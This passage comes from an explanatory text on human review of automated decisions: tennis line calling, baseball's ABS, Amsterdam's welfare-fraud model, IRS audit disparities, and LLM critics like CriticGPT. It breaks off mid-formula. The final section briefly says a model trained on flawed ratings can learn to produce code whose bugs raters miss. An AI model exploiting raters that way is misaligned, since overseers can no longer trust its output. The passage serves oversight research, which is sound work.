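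The size of the shift is uncertain because the data include only seven tournaments without review. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate on balls just out runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 16.3. There is stronger evidence that umpires treated the two sides of the line differently. The change in the error rate on balls just out was 14.5 points higher than the average change on balls up to 40 mm in, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9. But when the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

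### The price of being overruled

Almog and colleagues explain the shift by what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpires wrongly called the ball in, Hawk-Eye's ruling gives the challenger the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be restarted from the same position. The chair umpire must then guess whether the challenger's opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or replay it. Either choice can infuriate someone, so an umpire who is unsure has a reason to call the ball in.

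The February 2025 version of the paper uses a mathematical model to estimate how much umpires dislike being overruled. An umpire in the model can pay closer attention, which takes effort, or change how sure she must be before calling a ball out. The researchers estimated the effort of paying attention from calls made before review was introduced, then calculated how unpleasant being overruled would have to be to explain the calls made afterwards.

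In the model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. The estimated value of an overturned "in" call is about 0.1, and that of an overturned "out" call is about −0.37, which means that having a wrong "out" call corrected in public is worse for the umpire than having it go uncorrected. If umpires cared only about reaching the right result, a corrected mistake should be worth almost as much as a correct call.

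The paper summarises this as umpires caring 37% more about wrong "out" calls under review, but that figure applies only to mistakes that Hawk-Eye overturned. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average increase across all of them is about 17%.

Learning could produce a similar shift even if umpires felt no embarrassment. Almog and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to see a moving object as further along its path than it is, which would make some balls that land in look out. Umpires did make more mistakes of that kind before review, and challenges may have taught them to compensate.

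Calls later in the same match fit both explanations. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after it upheld one. After it reversed an "in" call, they were 6.7 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for this is weaker. Learning on its own should have made umpires more accurate, but their error rate rose by 7.3 points on serves landing within 20 mm of a line. Umpires' dislike of being overruled probably played some part, but the study didn't measure what they felt, and the link between that dislike and the change in their calls is an assumption of the model.

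### How a check changes decisions that it never examines

Players challenged only about 2.6% of points. An umpire makes each call without knowing whether anyone will challenge it, so any change in how she judges close balls also affects calls that Hawk-Eye never reviews.

So a check does more than correct mistakes. The prospect of review can make people more careful, but it can also push them towards the mistake that is less painful to have exposed. Parole review creates the same uneven incentive without a machine. California's governor mainly reviews grants, so a commissioner who dislikes being reversed has a reason to deny parole in a borderline case. The governor could then influence that denial without reading the file.

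People could also become careless because they expect the machine to fix their mistakes, much as a radiologist may relax when software seems reassuring. Almog and colleagues found no sign of this when they looked at all close calls together. But an umpire's mistakes are shown on a stadium screen, and private corrections might not motivate people to be careful in the same way.

To detect these effects, an organisation needs to record decisions before it introduces a check and, afterwards, to record each person's first decision separately from the corrected one. In tennis, television cameras had already captured much of this information by recording every bounce.

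### Tennis removes the line judges

Players challenged only 45% of wrong "out" calls and 42% of wrong "in" calls on balls within 100 mm of a line. The system therefore caught fewer than half of these errors, even though Hawk-Eye could measure every ball. Players very rarely ran out of challenges, so the limit on challenges doesn't explain most of the missed errors. They may not have noticed the mistakes, or may have been saving their challenges.

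Full electronic line calling removes this limit by judging every bounce immediately. The All England Club's *Operational updates for The Championships 2025* (2024) announced that Wimbledon would adopt it in 2025, including for qualifying matches. By then, all events on the men's ATP Tour and many women's tournaments used it, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). Wimbledon's system used more than 450 cameras across 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025).

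On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long. The system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the point. He had seen the ball land out, according to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, but ordered the point replayed. Kartal went on to win the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

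Somebody had accidentally switched off the system on one side of the court for a whole game, and it had missed three calls. The umpire, Helwerth, had made two of them himself without knowing that it was off. He couldn't settle the third with the old replay review because Wimbledon had abolished it (Associated Press, 2025).

The failure was hard to notice because electronic line calling signals only when a ball is out, so a system that is off looks the same as one that calls every ball in. A challenge system fails more safely. If Hawk-Eye had been off in 2007, the umpires would still have made every call, and the first challenge would have exposed the problem.

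The club blamed human error, and Sky Sports reports that it changed the system afterwards. The accident shows that an organisation that automates a decision needs a way to detect when the machine has stopped working and a procedure for a person to take over. One accident is not enough to show that electronic line calling is less accurate than line judges, who were wrong about thousands of close balls over the years.

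### Baseball tests both designs

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike; otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

MLB began testing its Automated Ball-Strike System in 2019. In the fully automated version, the system judged every pitch and sent the result to the umpire's earpiece. In the challenge version, the umpire makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask the system to review it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the review confirms the umpire's call.

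Wang and colleagues report the results of a survey that MLB conducted in 2024:

| Preferred design | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires make every call | 38% | 30% |
| System makes every call | 8% | 23% |

MLB explained its choice by citing a clear preference for challenges. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven MLB executives and 11 fans and found that technical feasibility, money, continuity with the existing game, and gamesmanship shaped the system. With challenges, deciding when to object becomes another skill that teams can be good or bad at. Korea's professional league has instead automated every ball-strike call since 2024.

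Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) raises the objection that if a machine can and should correct umpires' mistakes, a league could avoid those mistakes by letting the machine make every call. Preferring challenges is reasonable in a sport, which exists partly to entertain people, but nobody would accept a benefits office leaving known errors in place because claimants enjoy contesting them.

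### What a 54% overturn rate means

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* notes that catchers have the best view of the pitch and that batters sometimes challenge out of frustration.

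The 54% is the precision of the players' objections, not the umpires' error rate, because players challenge only calls they think are mistaken. Three weeks into the season, they had challenged one ball-strike call in 39. With 54% of those challenges succeeding, the system had overturned about one call in 72.

A sensible team won't try to maximise this percentage. Suppose overturning a call would gain the team G runs on average, and losing a challenge would cost it V runs later in the game. If p is the chance that the call is wrong, a challenge is worthwhile when

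p·G > (1 − p)·V, or p > V / (G + V).

*Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes two calls that show why G matters. Starling Marte didn't challenge a called third strike that ended an inning with two runners on base, though public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the first pitch he faced with nobody on base, which changed the count but little else. If V were 0.1 runs and G were 0.8 for Marte and 0.07 for Lowe, all invented numbers, Marte should have challenged if he thought there was more than an 11% chance that the umpire was wrong, while Lowe needed to be 59% sure. A team that challenges well at important moments could therefore have a low success rate.

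Teams may still be learning this. In the first postseason with the system, they challenged more often than during the regular season, and batters succeeded more often, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

Recall matters more if the aim is to correct mistakes. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that players didn't challenge many calls that the system would have overturned. Full automation would have corrected those calls too.

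Lee and colleagues also looked for changes in umpires' behavior, using 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, the zone that umpires enforced moved closer to the automated one than the trend in earlier seasons would predict. Their consistency didn't improve any faster than before. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the zone, but the adjustment didn't reliably last into the next game. They also treated players of different status more similarly than before.

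As in tennis, review seems to have changed the threshold umpires use for their calls more than their ability to see where the ball went. But MLB introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. Umpires may have moved towards the automated zone because they feared being overruled or because it had become the official standard for reviews, and the study can't separate these explanations.

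### A correct answer within seconds

Officiating suits automation better than most decisions because a machine can measure the right answer almost immediately. Hawk-Eye can also judge a ball whichever way the umpire called it. This avoids the selective-labels problem found in parole, where a prisoner's behavior on release can be observed only if parole is granted. Umpires have no information that the cameras lack, whereas a doctor might learn something from talking to a patient that a machine doesn't have.

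Hawk-Eye is so accurate that having a person review its objections would mostly add mistakes. In the hardship fund example, automatic reversal became the best option once the program's precision passed 76%, and Hawk-Eye's precision is probably far higher. Almog and colleagues argue that people continued to make line calls only for social, labour and cost reasons.

Hawk-Eye's average error in the tennis study was 3.6 mm, so even this system could misjudge a ball that landed a millimetre or two from the edge of the line. On clay courts, the ball also leaves a visible mark. Lars Graf, a senior tennis official, said in 2009 that the tour had decided against using Hawk-Eye on clay because its ruling might not match the mark the umpire was pointing at.

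MLB also had to decide which strike zone the system should enforce. The rulebook zone is three-dimensional and depends on the batter's stance, running from just below the kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. A pitch could clip the front of the rulebook zone, miss the rectangle and count as a ball on review. Wang and colleagues found that fans nevertheless praised the system for getting calls "correct". The cameras can locate a pitch within seconds, but MLB took seven years to settle on a zone and on how teams should use the system.

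## Choosing whom to investigate: welfare applications in Amsterdam and tax returns in the United States

Governments also use learned systems to check members of the public, such as people who have applied for a benefit or filed a tax return. Being flagged by the system doesn't decide what they receive or owe, because an official has to investigate first. But the investigation is itself a burden, even if the official finds nothing, since people may have to hand over their bank statements.

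In the student hardship fund, a reviewer who rejected a false flag prevented any harm, because the student never knew about it. But in a welfare investigation, the review itself harms an honest applicant, even if the investigator correctly clears them after a home visit.

Investigators in Amsterdam can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of the investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Dutch national government had previously used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits, and officials wrongly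 accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Choosing whom to investigate can also spare people an investigation. Until 2007, Amsterdam sent investigators to the home of every welfare applicant. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found errors. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

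### Fifteen facts about an applicant

A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, says these facts covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid close substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

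The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates how much each fact raises or lowers the risk score and adds up the results, so staff can see what produced a high score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third official, in the income department, made the decision. Staff in that department could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

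Smart Check therefore falls between an audit role and partial automation. People made every decision about benefits, but an application with a low score could skip the screening that caseworkers used to do.

### Four ways to count unfair flags

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

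| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false-alarm rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures. On the second, it appeared unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the third measure, reasoning that meeting it would spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly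 flag men than women.

Satisfying the city's measure would still have left a gap between the groups on other measures. The figures in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged the same share of each whole group, all of those flags would have gone to the 40% of non-Dutch applicants and the 53% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would therefore have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

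The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the model's bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50 cases worth investigating. The other 60 Western cases then count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, so both groups also have about 50 cases not worth investigating. This makes the model less likely to treat facts common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

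This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined, had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that treating migrants fairly on average doesn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of those in a particular neighbourhood.

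### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had aimed for fewer.

The training data help explain why there were too many flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. More than half of the past investigations in those data had been worthwhile, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The weaker program from the hardship fund, for example, has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 500 of 1,000 applications are wrong, it raises 350 flags, and 86% of them are right. If only 30 are wrong, it raises 115 flags, and 16% of them are right. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold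 would have reduced the number of flags.

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse found that investigations increased while the share that uncovered a problem barely changed, which would mean more false positives. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it published the totals from its tests. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals.

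It may be fairer to call the evidence of bias inconclusive. Suppose the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, and half of the 1,600 applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The evidence of bias would be stronger if the model made many more than 160 wrong flags.

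The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The story published by Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, and the model was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. But Lighthouse's methodology says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which fits the city's register. In that case, the model's results were compared with figures for different applicants from an earlier period.

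### The participation council's objections

In late 2021, the city had consulted its Participation Council, whose members included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating an applicant's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

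Officials removed age and some other variables and went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said the aim was to check only people who really needed checking. The city had addressed the complaint about age but not the one about proportion. Whether scoring everyone to find 3% is reasonable depends on what the scoring prevents, which the city had only projected.

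Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials could hide behind the system, which would make errors harder to correct. A right of appeal may do little to reassure people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system could use similar data and make just as many mistakes, but a person wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

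### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. He said it would have been hard to justify continuing if the pilot had shown that the algorithm was heavily biased. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

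Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping also meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. Caseworkers couldn't prove that they don't discriminate either, and 1,600 applications are too few to prove it for anyone. De Zwart also said that the city hadn't shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk, which seems a stronger reason for stopping. If the number of investigations rose but the share that found something didn't, the model offered little benefit to justify even a small chance of discrimination.

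In the Netherlands, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Measuring racial disparity without records of race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it can't use race to choose whom to audit. But *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study, first circulated in January 2023, covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

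The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked the method against voter records in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They calculated the disparity in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it, because they couldn't be certain which taxpayers were Black.

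In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same number of taxpayers. The first is 80% Black, and the tax authority audits 2.2% of its Black taxpayers and 1.2% of the others. The second is 20% Black, and the rates are 2% and 1%. Across both neighbourhoods, the authority audits 2.16% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of the rest, a gap of 1.12 percentage points. But researchers can see only the overall audit rate for each neighbourhood, which is 2% in the first and 1.2% in the second.

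- The first method counts every resident of the first neighbourhood as 80% Black and 20% not, and every resident of the second as the reverse. It gives a gap of 0.48 points, which is too low because it credits some audits of Black residents to their neighbours.
- The second method draws a line through the two neighbourhoods and extends it to places where nobody or everybody is Black. It gives a gap of 1.33 points, which is too high because living in the first neighbourhood slightly raises everyone's chance of an audit, whatever their race.

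The true gap lies between the two results. This isn't guaranteed, so the researchers used the North Carolina records to test whether the necessary conditions held. The two methods give the range from 2.9 to 4.7, and even the lower end is a large disparity.

### Any error, or the largest errors

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers, especially those with children. Within this group, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing which of these claimants' returns to audit.

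The results depended on the prediction target. Models that selected the returns with the most underreported tax didn't select Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. Models that minimised the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that find nothing to correct, tended to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Minimising this rate is the same as maximising precision, and it can widen a racial gap although it sounds like a neutral and even considerate goal.

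The next example, also invented, shows why. A tax authority can audit 100 claimants and must choose between two kinds of return.

| | Employees | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 60% | 30% |
| Average tax owed per error | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of claimants who are Black | 30% | 10% |
| Audits that find nothing, of 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Tax found in 100 audits | $120,000 | $300,000 |

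A model that predicts whether a return contains any error picks the employees, and about 30 of the 100 people selected are Black. A model that predicts the amount of the error picks the self-employed, and about ten are Black, although neither model uses race. But the second model leads to audits of 70 people who did nothing wrong, compared with 40 under the first. A tax authority that wants to reduce both racial disparity and the burden on honest taxpayers may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

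Looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax also tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers in the simulations, as did limiting how many complicated returns the IRS could audit. An agency with few skilled auditors has a practical reason to set such a limit, since it can check simple returns by post.

Smart Check also had a yes-or-no target, whether an application was worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Amsterdam tested the model extensively for bias, but changing the definition of a case worth investigating might have changed who got flagged as much as the reweighting did.

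In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chair that the agency's initial findings also suggested it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than other taxpayers. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially cut postal audits focused on the earned income tax credit and some other credits, and change how it selected returns for these audits. The cut alone would reduce the number of Black taxpayers audited, but the ratio of Black to other taxpayers among the claimants still audited could stay the same unless the selection changed too.

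### Why a system doesn't learn about people it never selects

Elzayn and colleagues could test different targets because the IRS audits some returns at random for research. Ordinary audits reveal errors only in the returns the agency selected, a selective-labels problem that also affects parole.

The problem gets worse when a system is trained on the results of its own selections. Suppose 5% of applicants in each of two groups make an error. In the first year, an office investigates 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. Because it checks so few people from group B, there is a 36% chance that it finds no errors there. A model trained on those results could rate group B as safe and stop selecting anyone from it, so the office would get no new evidence to correct the mistake.

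If the model had overestimated the risk in group B, the office would have investigated more of its members and found fewer errors than expected, and it could then have lowered the estimate. Overestimates therefore tend to get corrected, though this burdens the people investigated, while underestimates can last indefinitely.

Random checks can fix this. If the office also investigated 50 randomly chosen members of group B each year, it would have an 8% chance of finding no errors after one year and less than a 1% chance after two. But about 95 of the 100 people investigated in those two years would have done nothing wrong.

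Amsterdam's tests had a related gap. Lighthouse's analysis counts an unflagged applicant as correctly cleared if caseworkers also saw no reason to investigate, so errors that both the model and the caseworkers missed would not appear in the results.

### What random checks cost

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies the problem in financial fraud, where a company automatically approves payments with low risk scores and sends doubtful ones to analysts. Deng proves that past results and current scores can't guarantee that automatic approval is safe now unless there is a limit on how much fraud can have changed. Without such a limit, the company's records would look the same whether all the payments approved automatically today were legitimate or all were fraudulent.

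Deng's solution is to check randomly chosen payments, including ones the system would approve, and to assume a maximum rate at which fraud can change. If α is the highest acceptable share of fraud among approved payments, ρ the allowance for change since the checks, and δ the accepted chance of wrongly declaring approval safe, then the company needs at least

n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ))

checks, rounded up, even if none of them finds fraud. With α at 2%, δ at 5% and no allowance for change, that is 149 checks. If fraud could have risen by one percentage point since the checks, it is 299. If α is 0.1% and there is no allowance, it is 2,995. The method needs more in practice, because it tests many possible thresholds at once and some checks do find fraud.

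The analysts whose workload automation is supposed to reduce also have to do these checks. In simulations on records of online payments, with results arriving after three days, people had to review 27.0% of all payments when the company randomly checked 5% of them. When it checked 10%, the figure fell to 23.2%, because the company had more evidence and could approve more payments automatically. Checking 20% raised the figure to 29.5%, and checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the checks took more time than they saved.

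On one day in the simulation, the system approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts. Random checks of approved payments added 308 reviews. The system based its approvals on 6,643 earlier checks, 85 of which had found fraud. Such evidence is harder to collect when results arrive slowly. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions, with 20% checked at random, the system could handle 75% automatically when results were immediate, but only 42% when they took seven periods to arrive.

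Deng simulated the checks on public data and counted only the analysts' work. A customer may never notice that somebody reviewed a payment, but a welfare applicant will notice a home visit. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, about 97 of every 100 randomly chosen applicants would go through an investigation for nothing. In Amsterdam's first test, experts re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. They could do the same with a random sample of unflagged applications, which would be gentler than investigating those applicants, but they would miss errors that only a bank statement or a visit would reveal.

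## Language models that criticise other models' work for human evaluators and engineers

People who check the output of language models can't always recognise a mistake, because an answer may be long, technical or subtly wrong. Some companies therefore use a second language model to point out possible flaws.

Much of this checking happens while a company is training a model. A common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has four steps:

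1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and choose the better ones.
3. Another program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences.
4. The reward model scores new answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well.

If people miss bugs when they rate a model's code, the reward model trained on their ratings can learn to reward code whose bugs are hard to see. A *critic* is a model that helps raters by listing an answer's flaws. The person still decides the rating, so the critic has an audit role, whereas the reward model judges answers itself.

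Unlike a critic, an automated grader judges which answer is better, even if it also criticises the answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such grader. They tell a language model to write its own answer, compare two assistants' answers with it, correct any mistakes, and then judge which assistant did better.

### Planted flaws and planted bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model both to write summaries and to criticise them (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They asked paid evaluators to find flaws in summaries of texts that were new to them. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could use, edit or ignore them. Evaluators who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time.

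To check whether evaluators were accepting bad critiques, the researchers included summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a hidden flaw. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, nearly the same as the 73% for unassisted evaluators.

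The evaluators could have found the flaws themselves by reading the whole text carefully. The experiment shows that a critic can help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, which is easier than helping them judge something they don't understand.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. A rater may not know whether a criticism of unfamiliar code is right, so they had contractors plant bugs:

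1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractor described the bug as if he or she had found it during a review.
3. The contractor compared several critiques of the code, already knowing one problem they should mention.
4. A reward model learned from these ratings, and training made the critic more likely to write critiques that scored well.

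OpenAI thus used a reward model, which makes judgements, to train a critic that only informs them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The human critics also caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, although they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. A person had already noticed each of the ChatGPT bugs, so they can't be used to measure how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss.

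Another test partly fills that gap by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. If it objected to half of the answers, it exposed serious problems in 12% of the full set, but if it objected to a fifth, it exposed them in only about 5%, less than the 6% that second raters found unaided.

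### Finding more flaws and inventing more

CriticGPT reviewed a function that should open files only in a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir", so files in /safedir2 would also pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also criticised the function for only reading files and not writing them, although writing wasn't part of the request.

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include a real one, and also more likely to include a trivial or invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search method to control this trade-off. It generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

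reward-model score + w × number of problems listed.

The method adds w points to a critique's score for each problem it lists, then picks the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique scores 3.0 and lists two problems, and another scores 2.2 and lists four. With w at 0.2, the totals are 3.4 and 3.0, so the method picks the first. With w at 0.5, they are 4.0 and 4.2, so it picks the second. In the experiments, four settings of w gave averages of between two and five problems per critique.

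McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training, because they would have to repeat the entire training process for each one to find out. Their main tests used only code with known bugs, so those tests, like AAAI's test with planted errors, don't give a false-alarm rate.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented problems. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that CriticGPT missed. Raters preferred these contractors' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, so adding a person improved precision but not overall preference.

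OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes make rating mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic model invented.

### Judging work beyond one's own skill

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on problems where contractors struggled to judge the answer. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect this was because the critic couldn't spot the bugs, as it got only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

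A critic can help with work beyond a person's skill only if it finds the flaw and the person can confirm it. People can sometimes confirm a flaw in work they couldn't do themselves. One of Saunders and colleagues' tests used logic puzzles with many conditions, in which a critique names a condition that the answer breaks. Someone who couldn't solve the puzzle can check that condition in seconds. A claim that a proof uses the wrong approach is much harder to confirm.

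Later research partly supports the idea that people can judge answers they couldn't have produced. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people did worse than a small language model on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. But their accuracy was 53% when they criticised the model's answers, compared with 46% for the answers, and 56% when they criticised the model's critiques, compared with 48% for those critiques. These gains are modest, and exam questions have definite answers, unlike much of the work that models now do.

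Other researchers have tested *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate led people to correct their judgements, but it did not do so for weaker AI models acting as judges. This is the most encouraging result for people judging beyond their expertise, though it covers only ten topics, and a critic, unlike a debate, gives only one side.

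*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate. The experimenters had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, and many human judges made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This is a harsher test than most critics face, since people don't normally instruct a critic to defend a wrong answer.

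How a system presents its help also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts with an AI assistant tended to over-rely on it when they saw its overall judgement together with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. This is a reason for a critic to leave out its overall judgement, although a long list of serious flaws can have a similar effect to giving one, as in the machine-written reviews at AAAI.

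### Why OpenAI's code reviewer leaves some bugs unmentioned

Engineers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on before someone *merges* the change, or adds it to the shared code. Several companies now sell or use tools that comment automatically, typically for the engineer who proposed the change.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code-checking tool that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. OpenAI accepted lower recall to get higher precision, because engineers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

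Their reasoning weighs the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. If p is the chance that a comment is right, S the time it saves if it is right, V the time needed to check it, and F the additional cost if it is wrong, the comment is worth posting when

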